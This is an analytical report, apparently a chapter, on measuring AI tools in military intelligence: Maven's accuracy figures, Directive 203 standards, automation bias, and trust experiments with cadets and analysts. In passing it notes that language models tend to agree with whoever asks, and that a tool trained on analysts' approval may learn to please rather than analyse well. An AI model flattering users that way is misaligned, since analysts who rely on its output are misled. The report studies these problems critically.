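A perfectly calibrated tool can still be useless. If it gave each of the 10,000 objects a 1% chance of being a launcher, it would be right on average, because 100 of them are launchers, but the analyst would learn nothing about where to look.

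### The published figures for Project Maven

The best-known accuracy figures for a military system come from a Bloomberg report by Katrina Manson in February 2024. According to a summary, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. (This 84% is unrelated to GRAIT's identical score.) The training data contained mostly desert scenes, and Maven did worse in other surroundings. The news site Nordot gives the same two percentages but describes the task as identifying a tank, and adds that Maven's figure fell to 30% in snow.

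The difference between "objects" and "a tank" matters because a score for one large, distinctive vehicle may not hold for trucks or people. The figures appear to be recall, but neither account gives a false-alarm rate, so readers cannot calculate precision from them. If Maven had found 60 of the 100 launchers in the earlier example and wrongly flagged 2% of the other objects, 23% of its alarms would have been right. With the snow figure, 13% would have been right.

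In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson says the algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. The American team gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight on the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven, describes soldiers who noticed that a change in the weather had degraded an algorithm and worked with the developers to improve it. The users detected the problem themselves, which is some evidence for keeping people close to the output.

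The system was less accurate at first. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on the project, reports that more than half of the early detections in Somalia were wrong. Yet during a live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no human screener had seen. A tool with poor precision can still be worth having if it sometimes finds what people miss and its users can check its other detections.

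Those first algorithms also show why the unit of measurement matters. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson explained that the algorithms examined each frame of video separately, so the marks flickered on and off. The algorithms also marked far too many things, and analysts soon stopped using them. Suppose a person is in view for 300 frames and the software detects them in 150. Recall is 50% if the evaluator counts frames and 100% if the evaluator counts people, but neither number measures how distracting the flicker is.

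A correct detection can also lead to a terrible result. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a vehicle that people had missed but Maven detected near the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat. He said they were farm laborers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. A test of object recognition would count this detection as a success because there was a vehicle, but it would not measure whether the people in it posed a threat.

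The 2024 figures are out of date, since developers have had more than two years to retrain the models and the platform has added language models. Newer accuracy figures are hard to find, and officials tend to cite other numbers. At a conference in September 2026, they told Harper's audience about users and targets struck. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, a speaker judges the year by "how quickly you're running inference", meaning how fast the models process new data, and reports that delays had improved by 80%. GZERO Media (2026) cites Manson as saying that Maven went from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it included language models, and warning that people are losing the ability to cross-check. If the share of wrong targets stayed the same, there would be five times as many wrong targets each day.

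The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has a process for judging its models. The aim, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024), is a government standard for robustness and reliability. According to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, the agency has since written formal evaluation criteria and a standard "model card", which describes a model and its limits, and has accredited two models, one of them from Maven. Accreditation is better evidence of quality than speed is, but an outsider who learns only that a model passed does not know how often it is wrong or in what weather it makes mistakes.

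### Testing a model that only one person can grade

Some models have no outside test set. For example, an analyst might teach a tool to sort incoming reports by whether they bear on a particular question, and only that analyst knows the right answers. Software testers call whatever decides whether an output is correct an "oracle". In *You are the only possible oracle*, Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) consider how to test a model when the only oracle is a single user with no training in testing.

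Such a user can check only a few of the model's answers, so it matters a great deal which ones they check. Groce and colleagues tested several ways of choosing them, both in large automated experiments on data with known answers and in studies with real users. One method picks the answers the model is least sure of, another picks the items least like its training data, and a third picks items with few of the features the model has learned to rely on. The methods exposed many failures even when the user checked only a few items. Some also found errors the model had made with high confidence, which are usually the hardest to detect.

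An earlier tool by some of the same researchers gave users a systematic way to do this. People found mistakes significantly more effectively with the tool than with tests they devised themselves, and they assessed 117 predictions on average.

Checking the reports with a model's lowest confidence scores can be far better than checking at random for finding out what the model gets wrong, but it can also make the error rate look too high. Suppose a model has sorted 1,000 reports and got 50 wrong. If an analyst checks 20 at random, they will find one error on average, and there is a 36% chance they will find none. Now suppose 30 of the 50 errors are among the 100 reports with the lowest confidence scores. If the analyst draws the 20 from those, about six will be wrong, which suggests an error rate of 30% when the true rate is 5%.

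So the analyst needs both random and targeted checks, and should keep their results separate. The random checks give an unbiased but rough estimate of the error rate. Five errors in a random sample of 100, for example, are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. Random checks also offer some protection against a failure like Johnson Lake, which a search for doubtful or unfamiliar cases might have missed.

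A model taught by one person will share that person's mistakes. If the analyst wrongly believes that a certain kind of truck always carries missiles, the model will learn this, and the analyst will mark its wrong answers correct. A second analyst who grades a small sample can catch some of these errors. The first analyst can also relabel some old items without looking at the earlier labels or the model's suggestions. If the new labels match the old ones only 92% of the time, the difference between a model that scores 92% and one that scores 95% probably means little.

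### Analysis that has no answer key

It is harder to determine whether a government intends to use a launcher than whether one appears in an image, and often nobody can check a conclusion about intent until long after the report is due. US intelligence agencies therefore evaluate reports largely by how analysts reached and presented their conclusions.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*. The directive dates from January 2015, when it replaced a 2007 version, and a later amendment requires agencies to train analysts in the standards every year. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards, which include describing the quality and credibility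 of sources, explaining the uncertainty in the main judgments, separating information from assumption, and considering alternatives.

A language model can write text that appears to meet each standard but doesn't. Suppose a model drafts this sentence about a naval base: "The fleet is preparing to leave port, according to two independent reports."

Sourcing is the first thing to check. A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, calls for a numbered endnote whenever a judgment, an estimate, an alternative or a level of confidence depends on a source. The model can supply two correctly formatted endnotes even though one of the reports may not mention the fleet, or the second may only repeat the first and so not be independent. A reviewer can quantify how well the sources support the claims with the same measures as before. If a draft makes 20 factual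 claims and cites a source for 16, and the source supports the claim in 12 cases, then 75% of the citations support their claims but only 60% of all the claims have support.

The draft may also misstate the uncertainty. Perhaps the original report described only fuel trucks on the pier and its writer thought the fleet "might" be leaving, but the model's sentence omits that doubt. Adding "likely" would not fix the sentence unless somebody could explain the basis for it. Directive 203 assigns numerical ranges to such words, and "likely" means a chance of 55% to 80%. An agency can therefore check the calibration of its analysts, or of a model, once the outcomes are known. Of 50 judgments marked "likely", between 28 and 40 should have come true. For most questions, the outcome isn't known for months or years.

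A model asked for alternative explanations will readily list an exercise, routine maintenance and a bluff. The list is of little use unless the draft also identifies evidence that would distinguish between them, such as whether the crews have canceled their leave. Manson also points out that models tend to agree with whoever is asking, so an analyst who asks why the fleet is leaving may get reasons for a departure rather than doubts about whether it is leaving. A model can still help with this standard if the analyst uses it well. For example, some of the British officials in the study described below suggested having AI argue against a draft assessment.

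People also fail the Directive 203 standards, but a fluent draft lacks the warning that clumsy writing gives the reader. Few scores for language models on these standards have been published, so it is hard to say how often current models fail them or whether they fail more often than analysts do.

ODNI has a scale for rating reports against the standards, but *The ODNI Rating Scale issues abound* (van Gelder, 2019) questions whether the scale is reliable and valid, whether the standards are clear enough to grade against, and whether graders should combine the ratings into one overall score. A paper from the National Intelligence University says that the 2007 directive required analysts to state their confidence but did not define the levels, so different agencies used the same words for different things. Before comparing a model's drafts with analysts' drafts, an evaluator would have to show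 that two graders give the same draft similar marks.

A tool that learns only from the drafts analysts open, like or accept may become better at pleasing them without becoming better at analysis. The danger is greater where the same analysts also decide what intelligence to collect next, because the tool's choices then affect its future data. Careful ratings of finished reports, even if imperfect, could help by giving the tool a more independent signal, though a slower and sparser one.

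### Telling decision-makers how sure the tool is

The people who act on a report usually see none of these measurements. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned a study of what those people should be told, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024). Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly analysts and officials. They then ran an exercise on election security in which 16 senior officials received findings from an imaginary but plausible classifier.

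The officials were much more skeptical of these findings than they would normally be of intelligence from other sources. They trusted AI more to identify that something had happened than to determine why. They were willing to let an AI finding prompt an investigation, but not to take drastic action on it alone, and they wanted support from sources that a person could interpret. A minority asked how the model had been trained and tested. Those with technical knowledge led the conversation, which left others out of parts of it. One participant knew so little about AI that "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

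Hughes and colleagues propose to simplify the measurements in stages. Analysts would see the full set, including error rates and precision and recall at different thresholds. They would reduce these to two qualities, the model's accuracy and its consistency in the past, and then to a single rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would feed into the standard terms for probability and confidence British assessments already use. Officials who wanted more detail could ask for it, perhaps in a technical annex.

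A single rating suits busy readers and leaves responsibility with the analyst, who can judge the numbers. However, it hides the difference between a tool that misses things and one that raises false alarms. Suppose one detector has a recall of 90% and a precision of 31%, and another has the reverse. Both have an F1 score of 46%, because this common measure combines the two figures as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Yet the absence of an alert is fairly reassuring with the first detector and means very little with the second. An official deciding whether to stand down a guard force needs to know which one is in use.

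The rating also needs a date, because a long record of consistency may reflect conditions that no longer exist. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of machine-learning models became less accurate over time as new data drifted from the training data.

The exercise was small and used only one scenario, and the officials knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more cautious than usual. Hughes and colleagues also expected demands for assurance to ease as AI became familiar. Their findings are therefore better evidence of what officials wanted in early 2024 than of how officials treat AI now. They still suggest that a good measurement can be useless if the recipient can't interpret it.

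### What analysts' approval can show

When there is no answer key, evaluators can ask experts what they think of a tool. Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues (2022) did this in *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* with CISpaces, a program they designed with professional intelligence analysts. It supports the step between gathering evidence and weighing explanations, which analysts otherwise do with little more than spreadsheets and word processors.

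CISpaces represents reasoning as arguments that other evidence can defeat. For example, an analyst might conclude from a witness's statement that a truck delivered weapons to a warehouse, unless other evidence suggests the witness was elsewhere that day. The software identifies which sets of arguments can be accepted together, and each set is a possible explanation. It also records the source of each piece of information and can statistically combine reports from members of the public. These functions closely match Directive 203's standards on sources and alternatives.

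Toniolo and colleagues evaluated the prototype program with the Technology Acceptance Model, a standard method that asks people how useful and easy to use they find a technology and whether they intend to use it. The analysts compared the prototype with the commercial software they used every day, and the results suggested that they would adopt it. Their main complaints were that the formats of the input data and the output reports did not fit their organizations' standards. Toniolo and colleagues conclude that the AI methods themselves were sound.

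This is good evidence about usefulness, and a laboratory test of accuracy would miss problems like the complaint about formats. An analyst who has to retype every conclusion into an approved template may lose the time the tool saved. But the Technology Acceptance Model does not measure whether analysts reach better conclusions, and people can like a tool that makes a weak argument look well organized. An evaluator could test this by giving analysts old cases whose outcomes the evaluator knows but the analysts don't, and comparing the conclusions they reach with and without the software.

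### Testing analyst and tool together

Nearly all the figures above measure either a tool or a person alone. An organization that uses both needs to know how well they perform together, and it cannot work this out from the separate scores.

Take the Maven figures as recall, and apply them to the 100 launchers among 10,000 objects. The analyst finds 84 and the tool finds 60. Assume also that the analyst wrongly flags 0.5% of the other objects and the tool 2%, and that the two make their mistakes independently. The results then depend on the rule for combining their answers:

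| Who decides | Launchers found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 84 | 50 | 63% |
| Tool alone | 60 | 198 | 23% |
| Report anything either one flags | 94 | 247 | 28% |
| Report only what both flag | 50 | 1 | 98% |

A tool that is worse than the analyst can thus still improve the result in one respect or the other. But the assumption of independence is doubtful, because snow and camouflage hide launchers from both the tool and the analyst. If the tool found only launchers that the analyst would have found anyway, the third rule would yield 84 instead of 94, while still adding nearly all the extra false alarms. The person in the bushes in Somalia suggests that the tool sometimes finds different things from the analyst, but a single case does not show how often.

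In practice the analyst sees the tool's suggestions before deciding, so the two judgments are not independent. The analyst may accept a wrong suggestion, reject a right one, or stop searching the parts of the image that the tool left unmarked. An analyst who checks only the alarms can remove false ones but cannot find the ten launchers that the detector missed in the first example. How often reviewers make these errors has to be measured by experiment.

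A fair test would compare at least three sets of results on the same images: analysts alone, the tool alone, and analysts with the tool. Both groups of analysts should have equal experience and the same time limit, and neither the analysts nor the model should have seen the answers. The evaluator would report precision, recall and time for each set, and include some images from a new season or sensor, since an average over familiar scenes hides the worst cases. For written analysis, graders could mark reports on the same question without knowing which writers had help from a language model.

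The 18th Airborne Corps has come fairly close to this in its Scarlet Dragon exercises, which Probasco describes. Soldiers, developers and evaluators work through the whole process of finding, choosing and firing at practice targets, starting with simulations and ending with live rounds. The developers improve the software in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises. With Maven, a team of about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

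That test evaluated people and software together under realistic pressure. Its result is impressive, but it mainly concerns efficiency. The Army's further goal is for the team to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, including decisions to reject a target. Checking the quality of those decisions would require an answer key, which is easier to provide for practice targets than for real ones.

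Joint tests take up a lot of analysts' time, which the tool is supposed to save. Their results also go out of date quickly when the tool learns on the job. If a model is tested in spring, by autumn it has learned from a summer of corrections and its analyst has learned which suggestions to doubt, so the spring result is no longer a reliable measure of how well they work together.

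## When analysts trust a tool too much or too little

How well an analyst and a tool work together depends on whether the analyst accepts the tool's correct suggestions and rejects its wrong ones. Military crews have trusted tools too much and too little, sometimes with fatal results, and correcting one problem can make the other worse.

### Trust and reliance

*Trustable AI*, Dorton and Harper's article on naval intelligence, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a colleague or a machine. The definition comes from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004).

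Trust in this sense is an attitude, whereas reliance is what a person does with the tool. The two often go together, but an analyst may trust a tool and still redraw its outlines because the rules require it, or distrust it and accept its outlines because the map is due in ten minutes. According to Lee and See, trust guides reliance most when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for people to understand the system fully. Most analysts who work with a large neural network are in that position.

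Lee and See call relying on automation inappropriately "misuse" and rejecting its capabilities "disuse". They add that reliance is often a matter of degree. For example, an analyst might use a detector to choose which images to open first, but not to decide what to report.

Calibrated trust, which means reliance that matches how reliable the tool is for the task at hand, is a better aim than more trust. Suppose a detector is correct on 95% of summer images and 60% of snowy ones, while an analyst working alone is correct on 80% of either. With equal numbers of each, an analyst who always accepts the detector's answer will be right 77.5% of the time, one who always ignores it 80%, and one who accepts it in summer and ignores it in snow 87.5%. A training course that persuaded the analyst who ignores the detector to always accept its answer would make the results slightly worse.

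### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of error that this bias causes. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when an analyst skips a clearing because the detector marked nothing there, and so misses a launcher. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong guidance, as when an analyst reports a fuel truck as a launcher because the detector flagged it as one.

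Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. In a common example, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The crew was fighting Iranian ships at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

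Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the crew rejected the system's output. The 2024 account is more cautious, saying that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". The difference matters to tool designers because a crew that read the display and disbelieved it needed better grounds for trusting it, while a crew that misread it under stress needed a clearer display.

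The Army's Patriot missile system works much like AEGIS, but in its failures in Iraq in 2003, people trusted the system too much. In two incidents, Patriot units mistook coalition aircraft for threats, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system needed a person's approval to fire, and the person approved an attack on a wrongly identified target.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita attribute the contrast partly to the two services' policies. The Army made automatic engagement the default and trained crews with rote drills. The Navy had several sailors assess each aircraft and taught them that the equipment could be wrong. But the Navy manual they quote dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it is weak evidence of what the Vincennes crew had learned.

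A more accurate tool can also increase automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a tool makes 10 errors in 100 suggestions and its analyst catches five. If a new version makes four errors in 100 but the analyst, now less watchful, catches one, three errors reach the map instead of five. The output has improved, but the share of the tool's errors that reach the map has risen from 50% to 75%.

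### An experiment in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily people change a judgment when a machine or a person advises them to. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

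Respondents checked features such as the shape of an airplane's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They practiced for five rounds with no time limit and learned after each whether they were right. In the ten rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds and could see only part of the airplane. The last five rounds were harder than the first five.

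After answering, the respondent usually received advice from a supposed teammate and could keep or change the answer. The survey randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. In about one round in nine, the respondent received no advice and could not change the answer.

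People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. They did so more often when the task was harder and less often if they had done well during practice. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how background in AI affects reliance on it. They combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. They estimate that people with the least background changed their answers in response to AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. On this account, complete beginners are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge rely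 on it too readily, and people who know it well have learned when to question it.

The pattern is plausible, and it suggests that a short introduction to AI could leave analysts more prone to automation bias than no introduction. But the estimate for the most knowledgeable group rests on few people, because only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got full marks on both of the survey's AI questions.

Changing an answer is also not necessarily a mistake, since the person may be correcting an error. Right and wrong advice was assigned at random, so the adviser was right about half the time, however much testing it had supposedly undergone. Respondents were not told this, and anyone who knew it would have ignored the adviser.

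Horowitz and Kahn argued that the general public was a fair substitute for military staff because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to differ in their ability to identify airplanes. The 2026 study tested that assumption.

### West Point cadets compared with civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited all 529 students in a compulsory course on international relations, offered a little course credit, and received 236 complete responses. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

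The error rates cover only the easier rounds with AI advice, because a careful respondent could work out the right answer from the picture in those rounds. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and civilians in 9.0%.

The same paper also gives much higher figures, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. These come from a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age and sex. Most of the gap arises because the regression covers only trials in which the advice was wrong. The lower percentages also count trials with correct advice, in which nobody could make this error. Since the advice was wrong about half the time, leaving out the trials with correct advice roughly doubles the rate.

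A still better comparison would exclude people whose first answer was already wrong, because wrong advice merely agreed with them. The paper does not report that figure, but the practice scores, 77% for cadets and 52% for civilians, allow a rough estimate:

| Trials counted | Cadets misled | Civilians misled |
|---|---|---|
| All easier trials with AI advice | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
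| Only those with wrong advice (about half) | 20 of about 258 (8%) | 143 of about 796 (18%) |
| Only those with wrong advice and a right first answer (estimated) | 20 of about 199 (10%) | 143 of about 414 (35%) |

The last row is only approximate because it assumes that people did as well under time pressure as in practice. It suggests the published percentages may understate how much better the cadets were at resisting bad advice.

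The results for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that the two groups were about equally averse. However, the advice was right in only about half of the trials, so these figures imply that both groups rejected roughly 90% of the right advice they received. That is hard to believe, because many people must have had the right answer from the start.

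The way the researchers counted probably explains this. They recorded advice as followed only if the person switched to it, so someone who answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would have counted as rejecting the advice. The paper describes a filter that should have removed such cases by keeping only trials in which the AI's advice differed from the person's first answer. But the totals suggest that the researchers did not apply it to these figures. With five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, 236 cadets would produce about 524 trials without the filter, and 702 civilians about 1,560. The paper's totals are close to these, at 516 and 1,592.

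If this explanation is right, it undermines both the conclusion that the groups were equally averse to algorithms, which the near tie seemed to support, and the paper's finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues do acknowledge the related problem that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the adviser.

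Cadets were also influenced more than civilians by how well tested the adviser was supposed to be. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not. For civilians the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference to either group. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to testing as a sign of calibrated trust, and it was a reasonable use of the information the cadets had. But the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one, so the cadets were responding only to a description. A vendor's unfounded claim of testing might influence them in the same way.

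The study also illustrates the difference between trust and reliance. Cadets and civilians scored nearly the same on a questionnaire about trust in AI, averaging 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the civilians followed bad advice more than twice as often. An organization that only surveys its analysts' attitudes could easily miss such a difference.

### Why the cadets may have done better

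Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI helped the cadets, but they say they cannot prove it. Cadets scored higher than civilians on the knowledge questions (0.53 against 0.27). But in the regression, people's overall AI background had no significant effect on whether they followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that learning about AI protected the cadets.

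Timing may partly explain the difference between the civilians and the cadets. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after chatbots had made the public much more familiar with AI and its mistakes. The researchers argue that most people still know little about AI, so a new civilian sample would behave like the old one. They could check this fairly cheaply by repeating the civilian survey.

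Skill or effort is another possible explanation. A practice score of 52% is barely better than guessing between two options, so many of the civilians may not have understood the task or tried very hard, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The cadets still did better after the regression adjusted for practice scores, which counts against this explanation, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of ability.

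The experiment also differs from an analyst's work in that respondents always committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an interactive tool such as GRAIT presents its suggestion first. An analyst who has not yet formed an opinion may be easier to mislead. Errors of omission may be more dangerous when targets are rare, but the experiment could not capture them because respondents who received no advice had no chance to reconsider.

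### How intelligence professionals gain and lose trust

The aircraft experiments measured how people used a fictitious adviser in a survey. For *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) instead asked intelligence professionals about tools they had used on the job. They used the Critical Incident Technique, asking people to recall specific events that had made them gain or lose trust in an AI tool and then looking for patterns across the accounts. They collected 30 incidents and recorded which factors from a list each one involved.

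The most prominent factors were how well users could understand the tool and how well it performed. Most incidents involved at least two factors. In the early results, which cover nine incidents in naval intelligence, understanding or the lack of it was a factor in eight, including all five in which people lost trust. False alarms and other errors contributed to three of those five incidents, but nobody mentioned a lack of errors as a reason for gaining trust.

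A tool's unexplained output can damage trust between colleagues as well as trust in the tool. On an aircraft carrier off Virginia, a junior sailor reported a dangerous aircraft, and the officer in charge nearly called the crew to battle stations before realizing that the threat could not be there. The software labeled each contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out, but the sailor did not know this, and nothing on the display explained it. The officer lost trust in the sailor, the supervisor and their whole section, and they needed nearly half the deployment to win it back.

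Another participant, who collected intercepted signals, came close to calibrated trust in an imperfect tool. This person understood the system well enough to use it for tips about signals a human might have missed, but did not depend on it to classify them.

### The effect of colleagues

Dorton (2022) analyzed the 30 incidents further in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* and found 27 cases in which someone's trust depended on how other people dealt with the tool. "Supradyadic" means that trust involves more than just the user and the machine. In 17 of these cases, the important events happened before the participant used the tool. Ten of those concerned whether users or subject experts had helped develop it, and seven concerned the people who had labeled or entered its data.

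One participant said that among the people who labeled a tool's training data, "some analysts are good, some are OK, and some are bad". The labelers could not state how confident they were or answer "I don't know", so their guesses went into the data as facts. An interactive tool that learns from several analysts has the same weakness, and its users may reasonably want to know whose corrections it learned from.

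Seven more cases arose while people were using the tool. In four, someone who had reached a conclusion without the tool confirmed its output. In another two, participants lost trust because colleagues had come to depend on the tool and could no longer spot its errors. One of these participants said the experts "don't have to think critically about doing it". This is worrying because human oversight relies on analysts remaining skilled enough to correct the machine.

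The last three cases arose after use. In one, a participant lost trust because they had no way to send feedback to the developers. An interactive tool at least partly remedies this, since the analyst's corrections go straight to the model.

These studies are good evidence of which factors can affect trust, but not of how often they do. Participants chose incidents they remembered, and dramatic ones are easier to remember than months of uneventful use. Dorton also concedes that some cases may be about the tool's performance rather than other people, since an analyst who distrusts careless labelers may expect their work to produce a bad model. The researchers asked whether people had gained or lost trust, not whether the tool deserved it. Involving users in development may make a tool more accurate, but it could also lead people to trust an inaccurate one.

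### Explanations that calibrate trust

Dorton and Harper argue that a tool for naval intelligence must explain how and why it reached its answer. They write that a commander would not accept ".79" from an analyst as an account of a finding, so it should not be acceptable from a machine. Their incidents support this, because the sailor on the carrier would probably have hesitated if the display had included the labeling rule.

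An explanation can also be merely persuasive. Citing a review by Romeo and Conti (2025), *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs against automation bias encourage people to think critically about the output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

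An evaluator can tell a persuasive explanation from an informative one by counting right and wrong suggestions separately. In this invented example, a tool makes 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right. A correct decision means accepting a right suggestion or rejecting a wrong one:

| Explanation | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
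| None | 64 | 12 | 76 | 72 |
| Persuasive | 76 | 18 | 94 | 78 |
| Informative | 72 | 4 | 76 | 88 |

The persuasive explanation makes analysts accept nearly every suggestion. They make slightly more correct decisions than with no explanation, because most of the suggestions are right, but they also accept six more errors. The informative explanation leaves the acceptance rate unchanged and cuts the number of accepted errors by two thirds. A developer who measured only the acceptance rate would choose the persuasive explanation.

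An explanation is informative if it helps the analyst tell when the tool is likely to be wrong. At Johnson Lake, GRAIT misplaced a shoreline that had receded. A note that the model was relying on the old shoreline's position would have given the analyst a reason to doubt the outline. A general statement that the model had compared each pixel with similar ones would not have helped, because it would have been equally true of the tool's good outlines.

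### When there is little time to check

The US Air Force faces the problem of trust at much higher speed. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that the service will need new doctrine, training and permissions to make leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. But people can be comfortable with an unreliable agent, so making them comfortable is a different goal from matching their trust to its reliability.

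*‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which makes anti-drone weapons, told a conference in September 2026 that trust is crucial when an operator has only seconds to respond. Hiatt wants people to be in the loop at first but eventually to start the process and then stay outside it. His company would benefit from that trust, but his point about time is sound. An operator with a few seconds cannot evaluate an explanation, so operators have to calibrate their trust beforehand, through practice with the system and honest test results.

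Planning leaves more time for checking, but checking many plans can use it up. In an Air Force experiment described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an algorithm took 10 seconds to plan an attack on a target, while a person took 16 minutes. Some of the algorithm's plans were unworkable, such as one that proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. If an officer needed five minutes to check each plan, checking three would take 15 minutes, nearly all the time saved.

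Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's battle-management programs, recommended keeping the uses of AI narrow at first. Operators would then have a "fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like and could question the ones that seemed wrong. To keep that intuition, operators have to keep doing enough of the work themselves, and some of Dorton's participants thought their colleagues had stopped doing so.

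## How well people correct a tool, and how correcting affects their trust

An analyst who reviews a tool's suggestions can go wrong in two ways. Undercorrection means accepting a wrong suggestion as right, and overcorrection means marking or changing a right suggestion as wrong. Each has a rate:

undercorrection rate = wrong suggestions accepted / all wrong suggestions

overcorrection rate = right suggestions rejected / all right suggestions

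Suppose a tool outlines 50 lakes, 10 of them wrongly. An analyst who accepts three of the wrong outlines and redraws two of the right ones has an undercorrection rate of 3/10, or 30%, and an overcorrection rate of 2/40, or 5%. Either rate alone is misleading. For example, an analyst who redraws every outline has an undercorrection rate of zero but an overcorrection rate of 100%.

### An experiment with emissions tables

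Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured both rates in a task with known answers. They had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. Each screen showed a table and a suggested figure for one year and one emissions category, and the worker decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves to control the errors.

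They randomly varied three things. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to type in the right one. The first three of the ten suggestions were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 by finishing in the top 10% for accuracy. The results cover the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were correct.

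People who had to supply the right value made fewer corrections than people who only had to mark errors. They missed more errors, as Beck and colleagues had predicted, since accepting a suggestion was less work than rejecting it. But they also rejected fewer right suggestions, so their overall accuracy did not fall. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, sex, attitudes and other factors.

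Users usually have to give an interactive tool the right answer, because the model learns from it. They are probably more tempted to accept a wrong suggestion when correcting it means retracing ten kilometers of coast than when they can quickly type a number.

Whether people caught an error depended far more on the kind of error than on the effort of correcting it. They caught 82% of errors in the digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they needed to understand the rules to spot, such as the use of figures that did not cover the whole company, which the rules excluded. For the company BlackBerry, 79% of them failed to recognize a correct suggestion, because doing so required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity.

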